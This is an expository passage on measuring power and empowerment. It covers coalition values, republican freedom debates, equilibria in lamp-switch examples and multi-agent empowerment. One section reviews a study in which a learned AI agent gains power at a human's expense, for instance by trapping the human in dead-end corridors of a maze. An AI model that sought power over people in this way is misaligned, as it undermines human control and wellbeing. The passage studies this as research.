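When more than one person might act against Ann, the figure also depends on how well they coordinate. Suppose she has her own lamp, and Ben and Carol each have a button. If both press, the wiring reverses, so the lamp is off when her switch is up. If only one presses, the wiring stays the same and a buzzer sounds. The outcome includes both the lamp and the buzzer.

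Ben and Carol can reduce Ann to 0 bits by sharing a coin and both pressing when it lands heads. The buzzer never sounds, and her switch no longer gives any information about the lamp. If they can't share a coin, their best option is to toss one each. On half the evenings only one of them presses, the buzzer sounds and reveals this, and the lamp follows Ann's switch, so she keeps 0.5 bits. Aumann's definitions allow the opponents a shared coin, so the worst case under those definitions includes perfect coordination among everybody else.

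If Ann persuades Ben to leave his button alone, Carol can only sound the buzzer, and Ann and Ben together are sure of 1 bit. Ben helps the coalition only by no longer acting with Carol against Ann.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern valued coalitions on this principle in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), the book that founded game theory. The worth of a coalition S is the largest total payoff that its members can secure when everyone outside acts as a single opponent:

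v(S) = max over S's joint strategies of min over the outsiders' joint strategies of S's total payoff

Later work replaced the single number with a list. *Representations of Political Power Structures by Strategically Stable Game Forms* (2017), a survey, credits Hervé Moulin and Peleg with the effectivity function, which gives, for each group, all the sets of outcomes that the group is alpha-effective for. In one of the survey's examples, a kingmaker chooses which of two other people will be king, and the king then picks any of three options. In the formal game, all three people choose without seeing the others' choices. Nobody can secure anything alone, because the kingmaker can't prevent both candidates from naming the same option, and a candidate can't prevent the kingmaker from choosing the other candidate. But any two of them can secure whichever option they like. Each person therefore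 has a worst-case figure of 0 bits and each pair has 1.585 bits, even though the outcome is always an option that one of them picked.

### Harm that costs the person who does it

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's assumption is natural in a constant-sum game, where the payoffs add up to the same amount whatever happens. Outsiders gain exactly what the coalition loses, so they will do their worst to it by looking after themselves. In other situations, people often have something to lose by hurting others. A neighbour could burn down Ann's house, but he would risk prison and perhaps his own house, so a measure of her power that assumes he will do it is of little use for judging her prospects.

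*The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Dennis, 2023) uses a small game in which attacking always lowers the attacker's own payoff. Two players each choose X, Y or Z. If both choose X, they get 3 each. A player who chooses Y gets 2 whatever the other does. A player who chooses Z gets nothing and leaves a partner who chose X with nothing. Each player's worst-case value is 2, from playing Y. If both play Y for protection, each gets 1 less than if both had played X, even though an attacker would give up at least 2 by choosing Z.

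Li and Dennis study teams of AI agents trained to work together. They argue that it is worth accepting a lower score for some protection against a teammate that breaks down, is taken over by an attacker, or has its incentives change. They measure one agent's power over another as the amount the second would lose if the first took the most harmful action available for a single step. They multiply that amount by a weight λ and subtract it from an agent's ordinary score. X then scores 3 − 3λ and Y still scores 2, so Y is the better choice once λ exceeds 1/3.

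Li and Dennis prove that an agent with this adjusted score has the same preferences as one playing a game in which an adversary sometimes takes over a teammate for one step. In the one-step game, the weight λ is the probability of a takeover. At λ = 0 the calculation takes the teammate's policy as fixed, and at λ = 1 it assumes the worst. A larger version of the game offers five levels of protection. The unprotected choice scores 3 normally and −2 under attack, while the others score 2.5, 2, 1.5 and 1 normally and 0, 0.75, 1 and 1 under attack. The best choice moves up one level of protection at λ = 0.2, 0.4 and 0.67, so a slight risk of attack justifies slight protection. A pure worst-case calculation would choose one of the two most protected options, which score highest under attack.

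People who deal with one another repeatedly may have a reason to threaten harm that would also hurt themselves. Aumann considered a game repeated forever, with players who care about their long-run average payoff. A group that breaks an arrangement for a quick gain can expect the others to retaliate, and the arrangement is stable if retaliation could hold the group's average down. Aumann shows that the stable payoffs are those that no group is beta-effective for improving on. If the threat works, the others never have to retaliate, but the worst case still affects how people behave in ordinary times because it limits what each group can demand.

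### Hostility that nobody expects

Sometimes other people could stop Ann but don't want to. Philosophers of freedom have long disagreed about whether an analyst should still count what those people could do. Philip Pettit defends the republican view that Schmidt applied to Cohen's locked room. He says a person is dominated when somebody else has a power to interfere with her that she doesn't control. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit 2026) traces the idea to Roman thinking about slavery, in which a slave was unfree however much latitude the master gave.

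*The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson 2017) reports another of Pettit's illustrations, in which a doorkeeper leaves every door open but could shut any of them at will. If Ben is the doorkeeper in Ann's hall and never bars a door, her fixed-policy figure is 1.585 bits and her worst-case figure is 0. On Pettit's view, the worst-case figure is closer to the truth about her freedom, because she can go through the doors only if Ben lets her. This holds however unlikely Ben is to use his power, and whether kindness or principle restrains him.

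We can write the republican worst case as a minimum over a set Q of policies that other people might adopt. External checks on those people make Q smaller, so the worst case does not include every imaginable harm. Suppose a guard stops Ben from barring Ann's door 95% of the time, however much he wants to bar it. Her worst-case figure is 0.95 × 1.585, or 1.506 bits. Now take away the guard and suppose Ben wants to bar her door only 5% of the time. A calculation that uses Ben's actual habits again gives 1.506 bits, but her worst-case figure falls to 0. Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, likewise say that protection should make interference as improbable as possible in each case where someone wants to interfere, however unlikely that person is to want it.

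Interference that Ann controls doesn't count against her either. In another example Simpson takes from Pettit, someone gives a friend the key to her drinks cabinet and tells the friend to return it only at 24 hours' notice. When the friend makes her wait, the friend is following her instructions. A calculation in bits that covered only that evening would show a loss of power, so the period we measure has to be long enough to include her giving the instructions.

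Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer think that the probability of interference explains the unfreedom that Pettit attributes to domination. Moen places them among the philosophers who hold that a mere power to interfere doesn't make anyone unfree. They think a person's freedom depends on how likely others are to use that power during the whole period in which the person might want to act. Kramer imagines a giant who could overpower everyone but lives as a recluse. He thinks the giant dominates the people nearby without making them any less free.

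Even a small chance of interference can greatly reduce a person's power over time. If there is a 1% chance that Ben will bar Ann's door today, she has 1.57 bits today. But if there is a 1% chance each day that he will turn against her for good, the chance that she can still come and go freely after a year is under 3%. A measure based on probability can therefore reflect the poor lifetime prospects of a slave whose master is in a good mood this morning.

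Pettit objects that this lets people gain freedom by flattery. If Ann keeps Ben happy, he is less likely to interfere and her figure rises, but Pettit, quoted by Simpson, insists that nobody becomes free by "cozying up to the powerful and keeping them sweet". Carter and Kramer reply that a person who has to flatter Ben in order to leave can no longer leave without flattering him, and that losing this combination of options is a loss of freedom. Empowerment reflects this loss if the outcome includes how Ann behaved towards Ben as well as which room she reached. The two sides then agree about most real masters, but they still disagree about the giant and about a master so reliably kind that nobody needs to flatter him.

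Nobody disputes the facts about that master, and Simpson suspects that much of the argument is about words. It is natural to say either that the master won't interfere but could, or that the master could interfere but won't. Niko Kolodny instead locates the wrong in the slave's inferior standing, which doesn't have to consist in a loss of freedom. If Kolodny is right, no figure for the slave's power, worst-case or otherwise, will capture what is wrong, because standing is a relation to other people and can be unequal even if nothing ever blocks a person's choices.

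### Coalitions that could form

Simpson himself objects that the republican view proves far too much once people can act together. His example has three masters and a slave. No master can overpower the slave alone, but any two together can. In one version, one master is ready to attack and the other two are benevolent. In the other, all three are benevolent.

We can put Ann in the slave's position, with three masters who can bar her door after seeing her choice, provided that two of them push. Her figure depends on which masters the analyst allows to turn hostile:

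| Who might turn hostile | One master already hostile (bits) | All three benevolent (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody else | 1.585 | 1.585 |
| Any one benevolent master | 0 | 1.585 |
| Any of the masters, acting together | 0 | 0 |

The middle row corresponds to a test that Simpson takes from Kolodny. We assume the worst of one person, namely that they want to interfere, keep everyone else's will and policy fixed, and see whether the interference succeeds. Under this test, there is no domination when all three masters are benevolent, because one hostile master would get no help from the other two.

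Simpson thinks this verdict is wrong on Pettit's own principles. Only the masters' goodwill protects the slave, and he still has reason to flatter all three. Simpson compares the slave to a Dalit, a member of the castes that others treated as untouchable, who draws water from a well that higher castes also use. Within living memory, mobs have lynched Dalits for this. Suppose that every villager has come to reject caste and the man draws his water without thinking about danger. If he is strong and carries a knife, no single villager could stop him, but several together could. Only the villagers' beliefs have changed, and on Pettit's view a change of heart in the powerful does not make anyone free.

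Simpson therefore adds a test, shown in the bottom row of the table, in which a group wants to interfere and coordinates to do it. Almost everyone fails it, because any of us, even a king or a general, could be overpowered by some group of the people around us. Even the telephone subscribers in Gray's example would dominate one another, since with ten people sharing five lines, any five could keep a sixth from calling.

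Pettit could avoid this problem by denying that people have powers as a group before they form one. But he needs such powers to explain why the state, which protects individuals from one another, doesn't dominate everybody. On his account, the people can resist it, by revolution if necessary, which no citizen could do alone. Simpson argues that such group powers are real. His example is holidaymakers on a beach, who can rescue a swimmer by forming a chain and have that power even before anyone has linked arms. If the possibility of acting together is enough to give the people power over the state, it also gives any large group power over any individual. If it isn't enough, the state is unchecked. Nobody is free in either case, so Simpson concludes that freedom has to rest partly on other people's virtue.

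In *Republican freedom, rights, and the coalition problem*, Dowding discusses an earlier form of the objection and Pettit's short reply that only actual coalitions dominate people. Dowding points out that, on this view, we can't identify domination from a society's rules alone, because telling an actual coalition from a potential one requires knowing how people are disposed to behave and what they expect of each other.

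### What it takes for a group to be able to act

Ingham and Lovett (2019), in *Republican Freedom, Popular Control, and Collective Action*, accept that consequence and base their answer on it. They hold that a group has the ability to block someone's choice only if it meets two conditions. First, its members must have actions available that would together block the choice. Second, they would have to take those actions if each of them wanted the result enough. A single person who meets the first condition almost always meets the second, but a group that meets the first often doesn't.

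In their model, two people can stop a third only if both contribute. Suppose contributing lowers each person's payoff by 1 and success raises it by 5. If each expects the other to contribute, each gains 4 by contributing. If each expects the other to stay out, each would lose 1 by contributing, so both stay out, as expected. Even if success were worth 5,000 to each of them, they would be unable to interfere as long as each expected the other to stay out. Larger groups face more obstacles, because members don't know what the others want and may hope that someone else will do the work.

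Whether the man at the well is dominated therefore depends on what people expect each other to do. If the villagers reject caste and each believes that the others do too, Simpson's group is no threat to him. Even if they all secretly changed their minds overnight, none would expect support from the others, and the man could still draw his water. But if everyone knows that people in the region usually enforce caste rules and will join in when someone starts, the man is dominated even if the villagers at the well today oppose caste. Simpson's description doesn't specify which of these cases applies.

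Ingham and Lovett also consider single opponents who would have to be very strange to attack. If Ann's flatmate would go to prison for locking her in, only someone who didn't mind prison would do it. They treat this possibility as ignorable, because nobody would behave differently if it became common knowledge that the flatmate isn't such a person. They don't ignore the possibility of punishment by a slave-owner who only has to cross a hot lawn to order it, because if everyone learned that he would never bother, the slave could stop trying to please him. By the same test, a husband's legal right to keep his wife from working counts as power over her, even if she is certain he would never use it. Employers who don't know this will hesitate to recruit her, so she has less reason to train, and her prospects would change if his attitude became common knowledge.

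By this test, the hostile policies in Q are those that influence someone's behaviour. The test doesn't measure probability directly, although people can often ignore very improbable attacks. The minimum over Q may be easy to compute, but to decide which policies belong in Q, an analyst would have to know a good deal about what people believe about one another. Assuming the worst case seemed to make that kind of evidence unnecessary.

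Lovett and Pettit give a similar answer, using a woman who jogs through a park every evening. Any two of her neighbours could attack her together, but each would have to want to, know that the other wants to, and know of a plan, such as where and when to meet. Two random neighbours lack both the mutual knowledge and the plan, and either would take a serious risk by sounding out the other. Lovett and Pettit call a group that has everything it needs except the shared wish a capable team, and hold that only teams that are at least capable can dominate anyone. The white customers of a café in the American South in the early twentieth century were a capable team, because each knew that the others would help throw out a black customer who refused to leave.

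The case of three masters who own a slave together is harder to dismiss, since a word between any two of them might be enough to let them dominate him. Lovett and Pettit concede that the slave would have good reason to fear the masters before they had come to any understanding. They attribute this to the probability that the masters will acquire the ability to dominate him, and maintain that he isn't dominated yet. Their reply relies on probability again, just where Simpson's argument is strongest. If the slave has to be as careful before the masters talk as he would be afterward, it is hard to see why his freedom should depend on whether they have talked.

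The account has to explain why citizens can control a government without also being able to oppress whomever they like. Ingham and Lovett point to elections, rights of protest and a shared expectation that others will join in when officials break the law. These help people act together against officials, and people usually have no similar arrangement for acting against a passer-by. But a majority that can reliably direct its officials can also have them pass laws that a minority detests. Ingham and Lovett leave open whether the discretion to make such laws is a form of domination.

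Expectations can also change much faster than laws or locks. One speech, or one villager who acts first and is seen to go unpunished, may convince the rest that others would join them. Ingham and Lovett allow for this by treating the group as having had the ability all along if, once the villagers shared a hostile aim, a first move would set off a chain of others. So to find out whether Ann's neighbours could stop her, an analyst has to work out how each of them would respond to the others.

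## What changes when other people respond in their own interest?

A best-response figure assumes that other people pursue their own goals, and it gives the right answer in the case where using the records of Ben's habits gave the wrong one. An analyst who knows that Ben likes a lit room can work out that Ann has no power over how the evening turns out, even without having seen her leave her switch down.

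In return, the analyst has to know more. The calculation needs Ben's goals, which a worst-case figure does without. It also needs to specify what Ben knows about Ann's goals and her switch, and which of them moves first. Ben's policy q is then a best response to Ann's policy p if no other policy q′ would give him a higher expected payoff:

E[u_B | p, q] ≥ E[u_B | p, q′] for every q′

Ann's and Ben's conditions each depend on the other's policy, so the analyst usually looks for an equilibrium, which is a pair of policies that satisfies both conditions. Many games have several equilibria.

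### Setting both switches at once

Suppose Ann and Ben set their switches at the same time, and each cares only about whether the lamp ends up the way they want.

If Ann wants light, Ben wants dark and both know this, the only equilibrium is for each to set their switch by tossing a coin. If Ben were more likely to leave his switch down, Ann would put hers up. Ben would then want his up too, and Ann would want to change again. When both toss coins, each gets the outcome they want half the time.

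If both want light, they always succeed in two equilibria, one with Ann's switch up and Ben's down and the other with the reverse. In a third equilibrium, both toss coins to set their switches and succeed only half the time. This is worse for both, but neither can improve the odds alone, because when the other person tosses a coin, either switch position works half the time.

Now suppose each is equally likely to want light or dark, independently of the other, and neither knows what the other wants. In one equilibrium, Ben always leaves his switch down, and Ann uses hers to get what she wants every time. Ben gets what he wants half the time, and using his switch wouldn't improve that, because Ann's switch is up half the evenings and he can't tell which. If they swap roles, Ben always succeeds and Ann succeeds half the time. If both toss coins, each succeeds half the time.

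| Goals | What they do | Ann's chance of success | Ben's chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed, and both know it | Both toss coins | ½ | ½ |
| Both want light, and both know it | One switch up, one down | 1 | 1 |
| Both want light, and both know it | Both toss coins | ½ | ½ |
| Independent and private | Ben leaves his switch down | 1 | ½ |
| Independent and private | Ann leaves her switch down | ½ | 1 |
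| Independent and private | Both toss coins | ½ | ½ |

The wiring, goals and information are the same in the last three rows, but Ann's goal-based power is 1 bit in the first of them and 0 in the other two. Which row applies depends on what Ann and Ben have come to expect of each other. For example, if the lamp stands on Ann's desk, Ben may have got used to leaving it alone.

There are also equilibria between these rows. Whatever Ben wants, he can raise his switch with any probability q, and Ann's best response leaves him indifferent between raising it and not. Every value that Ann's power could take under a fixed policy of Ben's therefore also occurs at some equilibrium, so assuming that Ben acts in his own interest does not narrow the possible values here.

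Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, accept that such questions may have no single answer. They report the set of answers across all equilibria, and suggest also giving the highest and lowest values or assigning probabilities to the equilibria. Ann's power over the lamp would then be somewhere from 0 to 1 bit.

Another option is to choose the equilibrium that is best for the person being measured, as Chander (2010) does in *Cores of games with positive externalities*. Ann is then certain to succeed if Ben is assumed to leave his switch down, and Ben is certain to succeed if Ann is assumed to leave hers down. They can't both be certain to succeed, because they want different things on half of all evenings.

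Ben's knowledge can matter as much as his preferences. Suppose everyone knows that he wants light. If he also knows that Ann wants dark tonight, she gets dark half the time. If he thinks she is equally likely to want either, there is an equilibrium in which he leaves his switch down and she gets dark whenever she wants it, because he doesn't know which evenings those are.

### Letting Ben move second

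If Ben sees Ann's switch before he sets his own, he can always get the lamp on or off as he wants. Ann succeeds only when Ben wants the same thing, which is never if their goals are opposed, always if they share a goal, and half the time if their goals are independent. In each case, the chances of success are the same in every equilibrium, so it no longer matters which equilibrium is chosen. With independent goals, Ben has 1 bit of power over whether the lamp is on or off, and Ann has none.

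In the lamp example, moving second is an advantage when Ann and Ben have different goals. When they share a goal, it doesn't matter who moves second, and both do better moving one after the other than at once, because they can no longer get stuck tossing coins to choose their moves.

In other situations, moving first is better. Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024), in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, use an example in which one of the leader's two actions gives the leader a higher payoff whatever the follower does. When both move at once, the leader takes that action and gets 2. If the leader instead commits to the other action and the follower sees this, the follower replies differently, the leader gets 3, and the follower also gains.

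The commitment has to be real, because the leader would do better to go back to the first action once the follower has replied. A follower who expected that would never have changed the reply. So to know Ann's power in such a situation, an analyst has to find out whether she can bind herself, which a list of her actions and their results doesn't show.

### Changes that other people can adapt to

To compute Ann's empowerment, an analyst imagines her switch up and then down. The result depends heavily on whether Ben would learn of the change in time to adjust his policy. Hammond and colleagues account for this in their causal games, which are diagrams of cause and effect where some of the variables are people's decisions. They distinguish between intervening after everyone has chosen a policy, when the others keep their policies, and intervening before, when the others can adapt. A fixed-policy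 calculation uses the first kind of intervention, and a best-response calculation uses the second.

One example is a job market. A worker, who is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy, decides whether to go to university. The firm's automated hiring system has data on whether the worker has a degree but not on how hard they work. Getting the job adds 5 to the worker's payoff, and going to university subtracts 1 for a hard worker and 2 for a lazy one. The firm's payoff rises by 3 if it hires a hard worker, falls by 2 if it hires a lazy one, and falls by 1 if it turns a hard worker away.

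In one equilibrium nobody goes to university, and the system hires people without degrees. It may reject graduates, since none apply. If someone sends the worker to university without the firm knowing and the system then rejects the worker, the worker has paid for the degree and got nothing in return, for an average payoff of −1.5. In another equilibrium everyone goes to university and the system hires graduates, so the same intervention gives the worker an average payoff of 3.5.

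If the firm knows beforehand that every worker will go to university, a degree carries no information about who works hard. The firm's best response is then to hire everyone, so workers average 3.5 whichever equilibrium they started from. Hammond and colleagues also consider a lottery that sends a random half of workers to university. If the firm knows about the lottery, it again hires everyone, and workers average 4.25 because only half of them pay for a degree.

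Whether an analyst should hold other people's policies fixed depends on what those people know when they choose them, not on the order of events in the game. If Ann rewired her switch a year ago and Ben never noticed, the analyst should still hold his policy fixed. If she tells him today that she will rewire it tomorrow, he can adapt before she rewires it.

Often only some people know about a change. Mishra and colleagues extend the method to this case by solving the game in stages. At each stage they fix the policies of the people who won't learn of any further changes, then make the next change and let the rest adapt to it. They apply this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two prisoners each serve one year if both stay silent and two years if both betray each other. If only one betrays, that one goes free and the other serves five years.

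Suppose the authorities decide to release Alice and Bob if both stay silent, but tell only Alice. Bob still betrays her, since that was always best for him. If Alice expects him to stay silent, she expects to go free whether or not she betrays him, so she no longer has a reason to prefer betrayal. If she is equally likely to do either, the two serve 4.5 years between them on average, compared with 4 before. The offer makes them worse off in total because only Alice could respond to it.

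### A human who learns alone

*Instrumental convergence* (Harris and simonsdsuo, 2022), an early attempt to measure people's power alongside an advanced AI system, uses a measure called POWER, which is the reward an agent can expect on average over many randomly drawn goals. If two agents both played optimally, their POWER would depend on which equilibrium they reached, and since there may be several, the definition would not give a single number. The paper avoids this problem by fixing the order in which the two agents learn.

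Their calculation instead goes through these steps:

1. Draw a pair of goals, R_H for the human and R_A for the AI. Each goal assigns a reward to every state of the world. The two goals may be identical, related or independent.
2. Let the human learn the best policy for R_H while the AI follows a simple starting policy. In the experiments the AI moves at random. This stands for a human alone in nature.
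3. Freeze the human's policy, π_H, and let the AI learn its best response to it, π_A.
4. Compute the long-run reward that each agent gets when they act together, and repeat with new pairs of goals.

The two figures for a state s are

POWER_H(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V_H(s | π_H, π_A) − R_H(s)]

POWER_A(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V_A(s | π_A, π_H) − R_A(s)]

V is the total reward an agent expects from s onwards, discounted by a factor of γ per step. The formulas subtract the reward for the present state, which the agent gets whatever it does. The factor in front turns the rest into a weighted average of future rewards. Only the AI's policy is a best response, since the human's figure uses the value of a policy that was best before the AI learned anything.

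In the lamp example, let Ann be the human and Ben the AI, and suppose Ben starts by leaving his switch down. Ann learns to put hers up for light and leave it down for dark. Ben then learns his best response to that and gets what he wants every time, as if he could see her switch. If he wants the opposite of what she wants, she never succeeds. Yet she could guarantee herself a one-half chance of success, whatever Ben did, by tossing a coin to set her switch. Ann's figure can therefore be lower than what she could guarantee herself against an enemy, because under this method she never gets to reconsider after Ben responds.

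The first tests used a three-by-three grid, with 81 joint positions for the two agents. The agents could not block each other and could share a cell. When their goals were always identical, they had the same POWER in every state. The human's POWER was slightly higher with the human in a corner and the AI in the centre (0.9206) than with the positions reversed (0.9139). The human benefited more from the AI's freedom of movement than from their own, because the AI had learned its moves by taking the human's policy into account.

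When the two agents' goals were independent, the human's POWER was highest with the human in the centre and the AI in a corner. The two agents' POWER had a correlation of about −0.5 across states, so states that gave one agent more POWER tended to give the other less, even though their goals were unrelated. The experimenters then mixed identical and independent goals, and the correlation stayed negative until about a fifth of the goal pairs were identical. That threshold depends on how they mixed the goals.

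Part of this conflict comes from how the goals were sampled. Each agent had a separate random reward for each of the 81 joint positions, so the human's reward depended on where the AI stood, even though the AI was never in the way. If each agent's reward had depended only on its own cell, the AI's moves would not have affected the human's figure.

Later tests on a larger maze added real obstruction. Harris and simonsdsuo used a maze of 31 cells, kept the goals independent, and compared agents that could pass through each other with agents that couldn't share a cell:

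| | Agents can share a cell | Agents can't share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted agents (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted agents (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

The numbers are correlations between the human's and the AI's POWER. Obstruction reduced the conflict between short-sighted agents, because both had less POWER when they stood next to each other, but it increased the conflict between far-sighted ones. The far-sighted AI had the most POWER where it could trap the human in a dead-end corridor, and the human had little POWER there. Signs of this advantage appeared fairly abruptly once γ rose above about 0.9.

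Harris concedes that the construction is of little use for analyzing opponents who are roughly equal, such as two chess players, or agents who are unsure of each other's plans. The AI has complete information about the human's policy, and the human never considers that the AI exists. Harris considers the assumption that an AI learns much faster than people a useful model of the long run, but a less useful one of the transition to it. The AI's starting policy also affects the results. In the lamp example, if Ben starts by tossing a coin, Ann learns that her switch makes no difference and tosses one too. She then succeeds only half the time, even if Ben wants exactly the same thing.

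### Agents that are noise to one another

Shah and colleagues let all the agents adapt to one another, but each agent adapts only the mixture of actions it uses to probe its own influence. Capacity is a maximum over such mixtures, and each agent's mixture makes the effects of the other agents' actions more uncertain, so the mixtures have to be found together.

The calculation starts from the path that the whole system would follow if nobody acted, and works out how a small action by each agent would change each agent's later state. Write G_nm for the effect of agent m's actions on what agent n senses. The effect G_nn is agent n's signal. The other effects are interference, as when several radio transmitters share a frequency and each receiver wants to hear only one of them. The noise on agent n's channel is

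Σ_n = Z_n + Σ_{m≠n} G_nm S_m G_nmᵀ

where Z_n is the noise in its own sensor and S_m describes how widely, and in which directions, agent m varies its actions. With bell-curve distributions throughout, agent n's empowerment in bits is

E_n = ½ log₂ ( |G_nn S_n G_nnᵀ + Σ_n| / |Σ_n| )

The vertical bars denote determinants, which here measure how widely the sensed outcomes spread. There is a limit on how much each agent can vary its actions, because otherwise it could drown out any noise.

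Agents divide the budget by a rule called water-filling. Suppose an agent can push in two directions that work equally well, with noise of 1 in the first and 3 in the second, and has a budget of 4. It divides the budget so that noise plus budget is the same in both directions, as water poured over an uneven floor settles at one level. That level is 4, so the agent puts 3 into the first direction and 1 into the second, and its empowerment is 1.21 bits. Suppose another agent then starts moving about, which raises the noise in the first direction to 5. The level becomes 6, and the first agent's best response is to put 1 into the first direction and 3 into the second. Its empowerment is then 0.63 bits, compared with 0.55 if it hadn't adjusted.

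When one agent changes its mixture, this alters the noise for the other agent, which adjusts in turn. Shah and colleagues repeat these adjustments until no agent's mixture changes. The result is an equilibrium. Under certain conditions, there is only one equilibrium and the process reaches it from any starting point.

The lamp doesn't meet such conditions. If Ann and Ben each choose a mixture of up and down to maximise their own empowerment, Ann's best mixture is half and half whenever Ben's switch is at all predictable. That mixture leaves Ben with 0 bits whatever he does, so he has no reason to change his own. Ann can end up with anything from 0 to 1 bit, as when the two had private goals.

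Even a unique equilibrium of this kind is little help in predicting how the agents will behave, because the mixtures are used only to measure capacity. Each agent chooses the real action that would lead to its highest empowerment if the others' actions were zero. That assumption is wrong for each of them, since they all act at once. The patterns in the simulations come from agents that don't foresee one another's moves.

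In the simulation of two pendulums joined by a tendon, each agent can twist its own hinge and senses only its own angle. If one is much stronger, it tends to swing upright and hold itself there while the tendon restrains the weaker one. If their strengths are similar, both can get upright, but each then usually has less empowerment than a dominant agent would. Shah and colleagues also had the right-hand agent maximise the left-hand agent's empowerment instead of its own. The left-hand pendulum then got upright in many cases where it had previously been too weak to.

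The other simulation has a flock of 125 agents that move at constant speed and tend to turn towards their neighbours' heading. If they only follow this tendency, their headings converge and their average empowerment falls, because each has less control over its own direction. When every agent seeks its own empowerment, the average stays much higher, and the flock forms a band with two streams moving in opposite directions.

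In a flock of 100 agents, 99 worked to maximise the empowerment of one leader. The leader's empowerment rose, and the leader flew against the others, who lined up with one another. Its freedom to turn away from the group depended on the other 99 giving up theirs, so its empowerment in this case mostly reflects what they were trying to do.

### Coalitions whose outsiders look after themselves

The same choice of assumption arises when a group holds the power. In *The Core of an Economy with Multilateral Environmental Externalities*, Chander and Tulkens (1997) ask which international agreements on pollution would hold together, which depends on what any group of countries could achieve by itself. They reject the worst-case assumption, that outsiders pollute as much as possible to hurt a coalition, because doing so would usually hurt the outsiders too. They also reject the assumption that outsiders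 keep their policies fixed, because countries that notice a new coalition have no reason to carry on as before.

In their definition, the members of a coalition S choose the policies that give them the highest total payoff, each outsider separately chooses the policy that is best for itself, and all these choices are best responses to one another:

w(S) = Σ_{i in S} u_i(t*)

Here t* is the resulting equilibrium. Chander later extended the definition to games in general and proved that w(S) is never below the worst-case value. This is because the coalition makes its best response in both calculations, and the worst case is calculated over all the outsiders' policies, including their equilibrium policies.

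A small example with three identical countries fits Chander and Tulkens's model. Each emits p units of pollution, up to a maximum of 8, and the three together emit e. Each country's payoff is

u = 8p − p²/2 − e²/10

The first two terms are the benefit a country gets from its own production, and the last is the damage from everyone's pollution. If each country acts only in its own interest, each emits 5 and gets a payoff of 5. Now two of them form a coalition.

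| What the third country does | Its emissions | Total payoff of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Its worst | 8 | 0 |
| What is best for itself | 5.6 | 12.16 |
| The same as before | 5 | 15 |

Two countries acting separately get 10 between them, so forming a coalition looks far worse than acting separately under the first assumption and better under the other two. The third country would lose about 3 units of its own payoff by inflicting the worst case. In the middle row, the pair cuts its emissions, which makes further pollution less damaging, and the third country responds by polluting a little more. The third country gets 14.72, and each member of the pair gets 6.08. Chander and Tulkens prove that outsiders in their model always free-ride in this way, and that total emissions still don't rise.

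The fixed-policy value is higher because it leaves out this response. Reddy and Zaccour (2014), in *A friendly computable characteristic function*, prove that it is never lower than the best-response value in Chander and Tulkens's model. They use it anyway because it is much easier to compute. One climate model has 16 regions and more than a million variables, and 16 regions can form 65,535 coalitions. Letting the outsiders respond would require finding an equilibrium for every coalition except the one that includes everybody. Holding their policies fixed requires only one equilibrium and then an ordinary optimisation for each coalition.

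Even when everyone acts in their own interest, an analyst has to decide whether outsiders respond separately or together. Suppose three countries have an agreement that maximises their total payoff, and each gets 11.43. If one leaves and the other two stay together, the country that left gets 14.72, so it gains by leaving. If the other two also split up, it gets only 5, so it does better by staying. Chander and Tulkens's definition assumes that the other two split up.

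The remaining two get 12.16 together and only 10 apart, which seems to give them good reason not to split. Chander replies that countries can reopen negotiations, which makes this a repeated game. If the other two refuse to cooperate until the third returns, they give up a little for a while and then each get 11.43 again. The power a country gains by threatening to leave therefore depends on how long the others are willing to wait.

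## Can individual empowerment figures in bits be added?

Chander and Tulkens could add the payoffs of a coalition's members because they computed them at a single equilibrium. Empowerment figures often come from separate calculations that make different assumptions about what other people do, so Ann and Ben can each have 1 bit of empowerment over a lamp that carries only 1 bit in total. To tell when adding their figures makes sense, an analyst needs to know how much empowerment Ann and Ben have when they act together.

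### Two people, one channel

Capdepuy and colleagues borrow a model from telecommunications, the multiple-access channel, in which several transmitters send signals to one receiver. Ann and Ben are the transmitters, their actions A and B are the signals, and the receiver is anyone who observes the outcome R.

Suppose the situation repeats many times and both send messages at once, using codes they have agreed with the receiver. Write m_A and m_B for the number of bits per round that Ann and Ben send. If they choose their actions independently, their messages can get through reliably as long as

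m_A ≤ I(A;R|B)

m_B ≤ I(B;R|A)

m_A + m_B ≤ I(A,B;R)

The capacity region is the set of pairs (m_A, m_B) that they can reach in this way. Ann can send no more than a receiver who already knew Ben's actions could learn about hers from the outcome. Together, Ann and Ben can send no more than a receiver could learn about both their actions from the outcome.

With separate lamps, the region is a square because each person can send 1 bit whatever the other sends. With the two-switch lamp, the limit on the sum reduces the square to a triangle. Ann can send 1 bit if Ben sends nothing, or they can send half a bit each by taking turns, but they cannot both send 1 bit at once.

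Suppose there are two bulbs behind one shade, and Ann and Ben each switch one of them. The shade is dark, dim or bright, and when it is dim nobody can tell whose bulb is on. If both set their switches by coin toss, the shade's brightness carries 1.5 bits about the two switches together. Ann can then send a full bit while Ben sends half a bit. The receiver works out Ben's message first, treating Ann's switching as noise. Once he knows where Ben's switch was each time, he can tell from the shade where Ann's was.

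### What coordination adds

Two different maximums measure what Ann and Ben can do together. Total capacity is the most information their actions can carry if they choose independently, and joint capacity is the most if they coordinate:

C_total = max over p(a)p(b) of I(A,B;R)

C_joint = max over p(a,b) of I(A,B;R)

Joint capacity is never lower than total capacity, because people who can coordinate can also choose not to. For the two-switch lamp, both are 1 bit. For the shaded bulbs, total capacity is 1.5 bits and joint capacity is log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits. To reach the higher figure, Ann and Ben have to set their switches to the same position two-thirds of the time, which makes dark, dim and bright equally likely.

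To find out how much coordination can add, Capdepuy and colleagues searched the channels with two actions per person, four outcomes, and probabilities in steps of a quarter. Each of the four pairs of actions has 35 possible distributions over the outcomes, so there are 35⁴, or 1,500,625, channels. Joint capacity was never more than twice total capacity. One lamp that reaches this limit follows the switches when they match and goes on or off at random when they don't. Ann and Ben can send half a bit through it if they act independently, and 1 bit if they always make the same choice.

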